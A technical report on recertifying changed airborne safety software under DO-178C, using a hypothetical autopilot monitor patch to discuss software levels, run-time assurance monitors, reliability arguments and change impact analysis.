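# Recertification of changed safety software under DO-178C: can a patch be confined to the monitor?

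## How aircraft software is approved and what counts as a change

Aviation authorities approve software as part of the aircraft or equipment that carries it, so changing the software changes the approved design, and the new version needs its own approval. Engineers usually call this recertification; in the regulations it is approval of a change to the design. DO-178C, published in December 2011, is the standard that manufacturers normally use to show that airborne software is fit for approval. This report is about what DO-178C requires when a change is small and affects only a monitor, which is software that watches another function and blocks, replaces or disconnects that function's output when a safety condition fails.

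A manufacturer that confines a patch to the monitor can avoid verifying unaffected software again, but the changed system still needs an impact analysis and approval.

In a hypothetical example, an autopilot computes commands for the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. This is the monitored function. A separate monitor reads the commands and, if they stay outside a set limit for 0.3 seconds, disconnects the autopilot and alerts the pilots. If a runaway autopilot drives the elevator at 10 degrees per second, the surface travels 3 degrees past the limit before the monitor disconnects the autopilot. Suppose airlines then report that the monitor keeps disconnecting healthy autopilots in turbulence. The obvious patch raises the delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It changes one number in one component, but it also lets a runaway autopilot move the elevator 5 degrees past the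 limit instead of 3.

### What the authorities approve

Neither the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies software by itself. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the process for aircraft. The manufacturer submits a new or modified type, and the authority, in consultation with the manufacturer, establishes the certification basis, which consists of the applicable regulations and any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which defines how the development of the aircraft and its systems will satisfy that basis. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. The FAA also authorises some equipment under technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for a class of article such as a radio altimeter. That authorisation covers the equipment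 and its software, but installing the equipment in a particular aircraft requires further approval.

Software approval is tied to a product because the safety of the software's behaviour depends on the aircraft. Two extra degrees of elevator travel might be trivial on one aeroplane and dangerous on another, and an engineer cannot determine which from the monitor's code alone.

DO-178C is a means of complying with the airworthiness rules. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same content as ED-12C. Holloway and Graydon (2018) report in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, that DO-178C's stated purpose is to guide the production of software that performs its intended function, with enough confidence in its safety to comply with those rules.

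DO-178C is a standard, not a rule. The FAA recognizes it in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (AC 20-115D, 2017), which describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. Use of the circular is optional, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that the agency must approve it for each product or article. So a manufacturer that has committed to DO-178C cannot drop the parts that a patch makes inconvenient unless it proposes an alternative and the authority agrees.

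### Software levels

The amount of evidence depends on the software level, a grade from A to E. Engineers set the level through the system safety assessment, a separate process that examines what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Failure includes loss of the function, malfunction and unintended function, and Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than loss. The monitor in the invented example could fail to respond to a runaway, or it could disconnect a healthy autopilot, which is what the airlines are complaining about.

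Each of the five levels corresponds to a category of failure condition. A catastrophic condition would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, or loads the crew so heavily that they may not perform their tasks accurately. Major and minor conditions are progressively less severe, and the fifth category has no effect on safety. The table takes its pairing of levels and conditions from *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software with certification in mind, and its objective counts from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The rates come from the authorities' guidance for large aeroplanes, as quoted by Rushby.

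| Software level | Failure condition | Guide rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 |
| E | No effect | – | 0 |

(Older literature often has 66, 65, 57 and 28 for Levels A to D. Those are the counts for DO-178B, the 1992 edition.)

The largest drop in the number of objectives is between Levels C and D, where Level D has 36 fewer. Level B has only two fewer than Level A, but the counts understate the difference because some objectives must be carried out by people outside the development team, and the higher levels have more of these. A monitor's level, and whether it can differ from the level of the function it monitors, depends on the system's safety assessment.

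The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. In Rushby's version, 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10⁷ hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹, per hour.

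However, nobody measures software against that number. The objectives all concern correctness, and a higher level has more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should produce a lower rate of failure. One answer, which Rushby takes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. But software can be correct with respect to the requirements it was given and still not be perfect, because those requirements may be wrong. According to Rushby, most software errors come from incorrect requirements. The patched monitor could therefore meet all 71 objectives for Level A and still be unsafe if 0.5 seconds is the wrong value.

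### What an objective is

An objective is a result that the applicant must demonstrate. DO-178C also describes activities for reaching each objective and the evidence that would show it has been met. Holloway and Graydon point out that the activities are only suggestions. An applicant may plan different ones if the authority accepts them.

One objective is that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. High-level requirements are the first statement of what the software itself must do. For example, an autopilot may have a system requirement that a runaway move the elevator no more than 3 degrees past its limit. The engineers turn this into a software requirement to disconnect the autopilot after 0.3 seconds. A reviewer checks that an elevator moving at 10 degrees per second travels 3 degrees in that time, and files the result among the Software Verification Results as evidence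 for the objective.

After the patch, the sum is 5 degrees. The old review record describes a requirement that has since changed, and the new requirement would fail an honest review. Although the patch changed only one digit, the software team cannot decide alone whether 5 degrees is tolerable. The engineers must either give up the patch or ask whoever is responsible for the system requirement.

This objective is one of seven in its DO-178C table. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists the other six, which cover accuracy and consistency, compatibility with the target computer, verifiability, conformity to standards, traceability to system requirements, and the accuracy of algorithms. That project's compliance tool linked 16 artifacts to the traceability objective alone. Only the objectives for compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability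 apply to Level D software.

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning that makes those three sufficient at Level D, but found none in DO-178C or its supporting document. Rushby makes a related complaint about a Level A test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. The criterion plausibly serves three purposes: it makes testing thorough, it forces the requirements to be detailed, and it exposes code that no requirement can reach. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so a substitute method might achieve one and miss the others. Rushby was writing about new verification techniques, but his concern seems to apply to patches too, because an engineer who wants to keep old evidence has to know what it was meant to show.

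### The documents a patch touches

DO-178C names 22 kinds of life-cycle data, from plans and requirements to source code and problem reports, as the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows. Three of them make up the minimum that an applicant submits to the authority:

- The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes the software, its level and how the applicant intends to satisfy the objectives. For a patch, it is where the applicant can set out in advance what will change and which evidence will stand.
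- The Software Configuration Index identifies exactly which version of every item makes up the product, including the source files, the executable code and the supporting data. Even a one-digit patch produces a new version, and so a new entry here.
- The Software Accomplishment Summary is the closing account. In it the applicant states what was done, where the work departed from the plan, which known problems remain open, and that the software complies.

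The applicant must make the rest available on request. When a patch modifies software approved under an earlier edition of DO-178, the FAA also expects a summary of the change impact analysis in the plan or the accomplishment summary.

For software at Levels A, B and C, the source code and the design description are part of the type design, which is the legal definition of the approved product. An engineer who edits the source code of a Level B monitor is therefore changing the approved design.

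Software can count as changed even if nobody edits its code. DO-178C has separate provisions for modifying existing software, moving it to a different aircraft installation, changing its application or development environment, and upgrading an old baseline (the recorded, approved version from which a change starts). A new compiler, for example, can count as a change to the development environment.

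The same applies to data. If the 0.3 seconds sits in a parameter data item, a separately managed data set that affects the software's behaviour, the engineers can change it without changing the executable code. But they then have to show that the data file is correct and complete, an objective that Holloway and Graydon find even at Level D. Maintenance crews can load new software into many aircraft computers without removing them from the aircraft. The FAA's conditions for this are protection against corrupt or partial loads, a part number that the crew can verify, and a lock against loading in flight, but meeting them does not make the new version approved.

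### Three meanings of "recertify"

Much of the disagreement about whether a small patch "needs recertification" arises because the word can mean producing the evidence again, reassessing system safety or obtaining legal approval.

Repeating the evidence means redoing reviews, analyses and tests. A confined patch reduces this work because AC 20-115D calls for only the verification that the impact analysis indicates. For unmodified software approved under an earlier edition of DO-178, including a single component, the FAA accepts the original approval as the basis for a new installation if the software's service record and level are acceptable. If only the monitor is patched, the test results for the autopilot's control laws could plausibly remain valid while the monitor's timing tests are repeated.

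Reassessing system safety means asking whether the aircraft is still safe with the new behaviour. DO-178C does not contain this analysis. Holloway and Graydon conclude that the standard places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it produces. The effort need not match the size of the edit. A large rewrite that leaves the monitor's behaviour unchanged may need a great deal of testing but hardly any new safety analysis. The change from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds takes an afternoon to test, but it puts the 3-degree limit in doubt.

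Legal approval means that someone with the authority to accept the changed design does so. It depends on the regulations, including whether the change is major or minor, and good test results do not replace it. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) summarises section 21.101 of the US regulations, under which a change to a type certificate and the areas it affects must meet the latest requirements on the date of application, unless an exception applies. The committee is considering whether that rule needs revision.

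A supplier who promises a patch "without recertification" normally means that most of the old test evidence is still valid. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the other two matters.

### Whether the standard is about to change

A manufacturer patching a monitor at the end of 2026 still works from the 2011 text of DO-178C. EUROCAE's *ED-12C Corr 1* (2021) corrected only minor editorial errors. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (December 2025) lists the documents in the DO-178C family that the joint committee wants to update, and a successor to DO-178C itself is not among them. Under the current work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-117* page, new editions of the supporting information and the tool qualification document are due in June 2029, and a new edition of the model-based development supplement is due in June 2030.

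The FAA will probably revise the advisory circular sooner. The FAA (2025) described AC 20-115E as a potential revision, and a year later the FAA (2026) planned to use it for DO-395, a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, but gave no date. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* page, which lists the supplement under its European number, ED-337, still showed it as a draft in August 2026, after the June target had passed. The supplement could matter for a monitor built on an open-source library, but it would change very little for the autopilot's 0.3 seconds.

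## Setting the monitor's assurance level before changing it

Before the engineers change the 0.3-second value, they need to know which software level the monitor has and why. The autopilot may have needed less evidence because of that level. If so, a patch to the monitor also matters for the autopilot's approval.

Under section 2.4.3 of DO-178C, on safety monitoring, a monitor takes the level that corresponds to the most severe failure condition it guards against. If a runaway elevator could be catastrophic, a monitor that guards against it is Level A, even if it is a few hundred lines long and acts once in the life of an aircraft. The Australian defence regulator, DASA, similarly requires the assurance level of aviation software in general to match its worst credible failure condition.

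The engineers must also show that the monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect and is independent of the monitored function. Independence means whatever causes the hazard does not also disable the monitor or the disconnect mechanism. Suppose the autopilot and the monitor share a processor, and the autopilot gets stuck in a loop while the elevator is still moving. If the loop also uses up the monitor's processor time, nothing disconnects the autopilot. Partitioning is the usual protection against this.

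The monitor and the autopilot cannot be completely separate, because the monitor has to read the autopilot's commands. According to the FAA's comparison of DO-178B and DO-178C, reviewers now confirm that a component taking input from one with a lower software level can protect itself from erroneous input. A Level A monitor must therefore cope with a command that is missing, frozen or absurd.

If the system requirements do not specify how often a monitor runs, the software engineers also have to choose a rate and report it to the people responsible for system safety. The rate matters because a monitor that runs ten times a second can detect a runaway a tenth of a second late, and in that time an elevator moving at 10 degrees per second travels another degree.

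### How a monitor can lower the autopilot's level

The levels come from ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. According to LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, engineers allocate a level to each subsystem once they know how severe the failure conditions are.

A monitor changes that allocation because it transforms malfunction into loss of function, as Rushby puts it. When the monitor disconnects a runaway autopilot, the pilots lose the autopilot, which is inconvenient, but they can still fly the aeroplane. An error in the autopilot becomes catastrophic only if the monitor also fails.

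*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites the original ARP4754's suggestion that a Level A system can consist of a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor. Under the more general rule in later editions, if a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, the applicant can develop one to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to at least Level B. The autopilot's level still has to match the worst outcome it can cause while the monitor is working. If losing the autopilot during an automatic landing in fog would be hazardous, Level C is too low.

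This can save a lot of work because the autopilot is a much larger program than the monitor. But the whole system's safety argument then depends on the monitor. If a patch makes the monitor less effective, the autopilot may no longer qualify for Level C, even though its code hasn't changed. Raising the autopilot to Level A years later would require evidence that its developers never collected, and most manufacturers would surely rather give up the patch.

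### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

The same reasoning appeals to people who want to use software that they cannot verify at all, such as a neural network. They call the approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard practice for it in aviation, F3269. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It works as follows:

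1. An untrusted function, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the action would keep the system in a state from which a backup could still recover.
3. If it would, a switch lets the action through. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup.
4. The trusted backup, which is simple enough to verify, takes an action that keeps the system safe.

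*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) sets out what such a guarantee requires. The monitor must never pass an unsafe action. There must be a set of states in which the backup always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. The system must also start in that set. If all these conditions hold, the system never leaves the set.

The designer has to set the threshold so that the monitor trips while the backup can still recover the aircraft. In the autopilot example, the switch is the disconnect and the backup is the pilots, whom nobody has verified and who need time to react. A delay of 0.5 seconds is acceptable only if they can recover from an elevator 5 degrees past its limit.

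Simplex designs intervene too often. Bansal and colleagues began with an earlier design for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer detects obstacles by laser ranging, with a geometric guarantee of how tall an obstacle must be to be detected at a given distance. If the learned driving system misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical, the car brakes to a stop. In the new design, the safety layer can also use the learned system's lane detection, so it can respond less drastically to an obstacle in the next lane.

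They tested both designs in simulation, with faults that made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle. Each configuration had ten runs. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time. Both safety designs stopped the car every time, so it never finished the route. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the learned driver alone always finished, while Perception Simplex finished 10% of runs and the new design 70%. In a separate test, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose another path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

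Bansal and colleagues read DO-178C as prohibiting a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs, and they propose an exception for outputs independent of the monitored function. Under this exception, a monitor for an obstacle detector could use lane detection, which neither feeds the detector nor depends on it. The monitor could not use an image-processing stage that feeds the detector, because one fault in that stage could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

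The exception makes unsafe behaviour more likely when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f₁* be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe behaviour, *f₂* the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f₃* the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The old design behaves unsafely with probability *f₁*, and the new one with probability *f₁* + *f₂f₃*(1 − *f₁*). With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability rises from 10% to 19%, compared with 55% for a design with no safety layer.

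How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together. In these experiments, both outputs came from one end-to-end network that used the same cameras and laser, so joint failures might not be rare. The experiments assumed correct lane detection and working sensors throughout, so they cannot show how common joint failures are. A patch that connects the monitor to one more input may undo the monitor's independence, even if it changes only a few lines of code.

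### Monitors for a learned runway detector

It is harder to monitor a learned function when no simple independent check exists. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They put three monitors in series:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks from the aircraft's position and attitude that it is on a normal approach. It uses fixed rules, so engineers can verify it in the ordinary way.
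- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values compared with the training set.
- A model monitor looks at values inside the network and rejects detections whose values fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

They ran the network on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen in training, and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or placed it inaccurately. The table gives their results per 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the others.

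| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cuts the number of undetected errors by almost half, but it does so by rejecting 408 of every 1,000 images, three quarters of which were fine. The output is still wrong for 17.7% of the images that get through. On these images, the image monitor is barely better than rejecting the same number at random.

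The image monitor is much better at catching errors on damaged images. With light random noise, the network was wrong on 319 of 1,000 images. The image monitor rejected all 319, but it also rejected 679 of the 681 that the network got right. The model monitor caught only 39 of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

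### What a stricter threshold does to the hazard rate

Both experiments involve the same trade-off as the autopilot. A monitor can miss a real danger, or it can trip when there is none, and a change that reduces one usually increases the other. A simple formula combines them:

hazard rate = (unsafe-output rate × miss probability) + (false-trip rate × probability that a false trip causes harm)

Suppose the autopilot produces an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses five in a million of these commands. The monitor also trips falsely once in a million hours, and one false trip in 10,000 causes harm, perhaps because it happens close to the ground. An engineer proposes a stricter threshold that halves the misses but makes false trips a hundred times as common.

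| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Miss probability | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| False trips per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability that a false trip causes harm | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazard from misses, per hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hazard from false trips, per hour | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total per hour** | **6 × 10⁻¹⁰** | **about 10⁻⁸** |

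The change halves the number of runaways the monitor misses but makes a catastrophic condition about 17 times more likely overall. The original total is below the guide rate of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition, while the new total is ten times that rate. Halving the misses would have been worthwhile only if false trips had stayed below 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Read from right to left, the table shows the effect of relaxing the threshold, as the complaining airlines want. The fleet in Rushby's calculation, which flies 300,000 hours a year, would go from about 30 false disconnections a year with the stricter threshold to about one every three years with the original. Relaxing an oversensitive monitor can therefore make the aircraft safer, and the patch from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds might do so.

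But the formula depends on what counts as a miss. A monitor that disconnects after 0.5 seconds lets a runaway at 10 degrees per second move the elevator 5 degrees. If the aircraft cannot tolerate that much extra travel, the monitor has missed every such runaway, however reliably it works. If all the unsafe commands are of this kind, the miss probability is 1 and the hazard rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The engineers therefore need to establish whether the aircraft can tolerate the 5 degrees before they calculate the hazard rate.

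### Where the probabilities could come from

DO-178C supplies none of these numbers. It assigns no failure probability to software errors, and an engineer cannot look up the miss probability of a Level A monitor. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the omission of such probabilities from the assurance guidelines is intentional.

Pai expects this to change for learned components, because their errors are partly a matter of statistics. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, the system fails when there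 are seven or more misses:

P(failure) = Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

The result equals the allowance when *p* is about 0.124, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This requirement is surprisingly modest, but the calculation treats the 12 images as independent. If the network misses a sign in one image because of mud, it will probably miss the sign in the next. In the extreme case where the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance.

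Like the autopilot monitor's 0.3 seconds, the rule of six images in 12 makes the system wait for repeated evidence before it acts. Someone could change either number in a minute.

### The argument for a "possibly perfect" monitor

For conventional software, Littlewood and Rushby offer another way to arrive at a number. The idea grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain in the early 1990s. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected to show that it was free of faults. Instead, it had to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A second, hard-wired system was so simple that it might have had no design faults. Either system could shut down the reactor.

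Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such channels is wrong because some situations are harder than others, and a situation that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and on the same demands, the pair also fails once in 1,000 demands. Experiments have confirmed that independently written programs do not fail independently.

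Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They use the probability that the channel is not perfect, where perfect again means that it never suffers a safety failure. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
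3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fact about the whole program and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that it is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether the complex channel will fail this time.

It follows that P(system fails) ≤ *p*(complex channel fails) × *p*(simple channel is imperfect). For these two events multiplication is legitimate.

That result takes both probabilities as known. Assessors have to estimate them, and one doubt can affect both estimates, such as a doubt about whether the developers of both channels misunderstood what the system was for. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for failure of the complex channel and 10⁻² for imperfection of the simple one, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from *C*. Even if both of the other values were 10⁻⁴, the total could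 not fall below 10⁻⁵.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles dependent beliefs differently, by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that one value is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the other is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

An autopilot works continuously, unlike a reactor's shutdown system, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates for aircraft monitors. The rate of undetected failures is at most *M₁* + *F* × *P*, where *F* is the failure rate of the monitored function, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M₁* covers shared parts such as sensors. This closely resembles the hazard formula above, which left out the shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms in a similar way.

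With *F* at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the illustration requires the monitor's probability of imperfection to be 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the range of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. Even a probability of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁸ per hour from misses alone, ten times the guide rate. The illustration's false-trip rate of 10⁻⁶ is easier to defend. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that testing could show a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻³ for an imperfect monitor, and multiplying that by a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection gives 10⁻⁶.

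### Objections to the argument

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. The record of certified software offers some guidance, but Rushby reads it pessimistically. When he wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software, but several incidents had involved it. He estimated that recent software might fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. At that rate, if system testing ensures that imperfect software fails at most once in 1,000 cases, Level A might achieve only a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection. This estimate is very rough and was made for DO-178B, but it happens to match the optimistic end of the credible range.

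The claim of perfection also requires a very simple monitor. For this reason, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) describes the cases where the product rule holds as special. The paper relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that it makes no practical difference over the life of a fleet. Neither perfection nor quasi-perfection can be claimed for monitors like the learned ones for runway detection, which fail in ordinary use.

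A more serious difficulty in the autopilot's case is that a monitor can work perfectly and check the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data bus. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had not failed, because it did what its designers had specified.

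They conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for the choice of what to monitor. A roll-rate limit is a better sign of a faulty bus in some situations than in others, so its quality is a matter of reliability. The same applies to using 0.3 seconds outside the limit as a sign of a runaway autopilot, which is evidently unreliable in turbulence.

### What a patch does to earned confidence

According to Littlewood and Rushby, if the testing or analysis for assurance reveals a fault, "the claim of perfection is destroyed", and the developers must replace the whole channel. The methods that were supposed to produce a perfect program have produced an imperfect one, and it may contain other faults. Repairs earlier in development may be acceptable.

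Manufacturers routinely modify approved aviation software, but one that relies on the monitor's possible perfection needs a fresh argument for the patched version. Suppose the old monitor had a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection and there is a 1% chance that the patch introduces a new fault. The new probability of imperfection can then be as high as 1.1%. With an autopilot that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the bound on undetected failures rises 11-fold, from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and doubt about the patch accounts for nearly all of the new bound.

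Patching the monitor means losing the old version's service record, but that record provides little evidence about missed runaways. In the illustration, the fleet gives the monitor about 30 real runaways a year. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than five in a million, the airlines would need about 600,000 runaways without a miss, which would take 20,000 years. Service experience provides much more evidence about false trips, because every flight hour tests for them, and the patched monitor has to build up that evidence again.

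Analysis is more likely than experience to still apply after a change. If the engineers had proved that the monitor disconnects the autopilot correctly for any delay up to one second, the proof would cover 0.5 seconds as well as 0.3, provided the code is otherwise identical. A test of disconnection at 0.3 seconds covers only the old value.

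## Analysing the impact of the patch

Before anyone edits the monitor, the engineers carry out a change impact analysis to identify what the patch alters, what else it affects and what they must verify again. The manufacturer uses the analysis to decide which old evidence to keep. If the engineers overlook an effect, they will probably not test for it.

### The procedure in order

The FAA sets out the procedure in paragraph 9.b of AC 20-115D, and EASA's is the same in substance. It applies to software approved under one of the three earlier editions of DO-178. For a monitor first approved under DO-178C, engineers can go straight to section 12.1 of the standard, which covers changes to existing software.

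The applicant takes these steps:

1. Check the service history for safety-related difficulties, airworthiness directives (legal orders to correct an unsafe condition) and open problem reports that could affect safety, and plan how to resolve them.
2. Confirm that the software's existing level is high enough for the level that the safety assessment assigns.
3. Run the change impact analysis to determine the extent of the change, its effects and the verification it needs.
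4. Carry out that verification.
5. Summarise the results of the analysis in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification or the Software Accomplishment Summary.

The service history matters because old problems can combine with the patch. Suppose the manufacturer has an open report that the autopilot's disconnect mechanism is sometimes 0.1 seconds slow. The engineers left it open because a runaway during a slow disconnect would move the elevator 4 degrees past its limit instead of 3, which they judged tolerable on rare occasions. With the patch, it would move 6 degrees past the limit, which nobody has assessed. EASA's *AMC 20-189* (2022) gives common guidance on managing open problem reports. EASA and the FAA developed it jointly because the existing guidance for systems, software and electronic hardware was inconsistent and incomplete.

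The applicant must also correct any deficiency in the development process before modifying the software. A deficiency is a failure to meet one of the standard's objectives, such as skipping a timing review. If the reviewers did their work properly but the system requirement specified the wrong delay, the process was not deficient.

The level check can stop a patch before the engineers look at any code. DO-178A, the 1985 edition, had three levels, and the FAA accepts its Level 2 for today's Levels B, C and D. The autopilot's monitor needs Level A, so if its developers worked to the old Level 2, the manufacturer has to upgrade the whole baseline, however small the patch.

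After the impact analysis, the applicant decides which edition of DO-178 to use for the change. It may keep the edition used for the original approval if it has maintained the plans, processes and development environment, can still use them, and does not want to declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. If it uses model-based development, object-oriented technology or formal methods, the FAA must also have accepted its processes for these on an earlier project. An applicant that does not meet these conditions must update all its processes to DO-178C. Even a one-digit patch could therefore be expensive for a company that no longer has its original compiler.

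### What the analysis has to cover

ARP4754B distinguishes four kinds of modification: adding a new function to the aircraft, replacing one system or item with another, adapting an existing one to a different type of aircraft, and modifying one without adding a function. The change from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds is the last kind. This classification gives the engineers a starting point, but a modification that adds no function can still make an existing function less safe.

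For the software itself, the engineers use section 12.1.1 of DO-178C. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order for its certification staff and the people authorised to act for it, summarised the DO-178B version of the section. The section identifies the analyses for a proposed change and calls for the change and every area it affects to be verified again.

The recertification effort depends on how much software the change affects. The FAA's order treated software as unaffected if nobody had changed it and analyses of control flow, data flow, memory and timing showed that the change did not reach it. Even if the engineers left the autopilot's control laws alone, someone has to do these analyses before the control laws can count as unaffected.

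The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), also known as AC 00-69, lists what to examine. The analysis first identifies the released baseline, then summarises the changes, describes the problem reports that the patch will correct and lists any new functions. Eight more items follow, shown here with the answers an engineer might give for the longer delay.

| Item | Effect of raising the delay to 0.5 seconds |
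|---|---|
| Software level | Remains A unless the safety assessment changes |
| Development or verification environment | Changes if the old compiler or test rig is no longer available |
| Software processes | Unchanged if the team still follows the approved plans |
| Tools | Unchanged unless the team adopts a new version or uses a tool differently |
| Processor, other hardware and their interfaces | Unchanged |
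| Configuration data | Changes if the delay sits in a parameter data item |
| Software interfaces and input/output | Same signals, but the disconnect command comes 0.2 seconds later |
| Requirements, design, architecture and code | The delay changes, and so may anything that relies on it |

For each item that applies, the engineers describe the effect and say what they will do about it. In the last row they have to include the parts the change affects as well as the parts they edit. The FAA describes the list as best practice, "not intended as guidance", so an applicant can organise the analysis differently.

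### The ten analyses in Order 8110.49

Chapter 11 of the FAA's order had a more detailed list of ten analyses, which the applicant was to carry out where they applied. Comparing two possible patches helps show what each analysis is for. One raises the delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The other keeps the old delay and adds a filter that reads the aircraft's vertical acceleration, so the monitor can distinguish turbulence from a runaway autopilot.

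The engineers start with traceability analysis, following the links between requirements, design, code and tests to list everything that could depend on the change. For the longer delay, they should find the timing requirement, a constant in the code and a test that expects a disconnection after 0.3 seconds.

They also examine the code around the constant. Suppose the monitor runs 600 times a second and counts how many times in a row the command has been outside its limit. The counter can only count to 255. A delay of 0.3 seconds requires a count of 180, which fits. A delay of 0.5 seconds requires a count of 300, but the counter returns to zero after 255, so the patched monitor never disconnects the autopilot. The FAA lists this kind of wrap-around among the errors that developers should foresee in the design. For Levels A and B, it also recommends considering runtime protection.

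Memory margin analysis and timing margin analysis measure how much spare memory and processor time the patch leaves. If the monitor stores recent commands instead of counting, the longer delay requires 300 stored values instead of 180, which takes another 480 bytes at four bytes each. In a monitor that already uses 7,400 of its 8,000 bytes, this reduces the spare memory from 7.5% to 1.5%. The filter is more likely to use up processor time. If the monitor has 1 millisecond for each run and uses 0.85, a filter that needs another 0.08 reduces the spare time from 15% to 7%.

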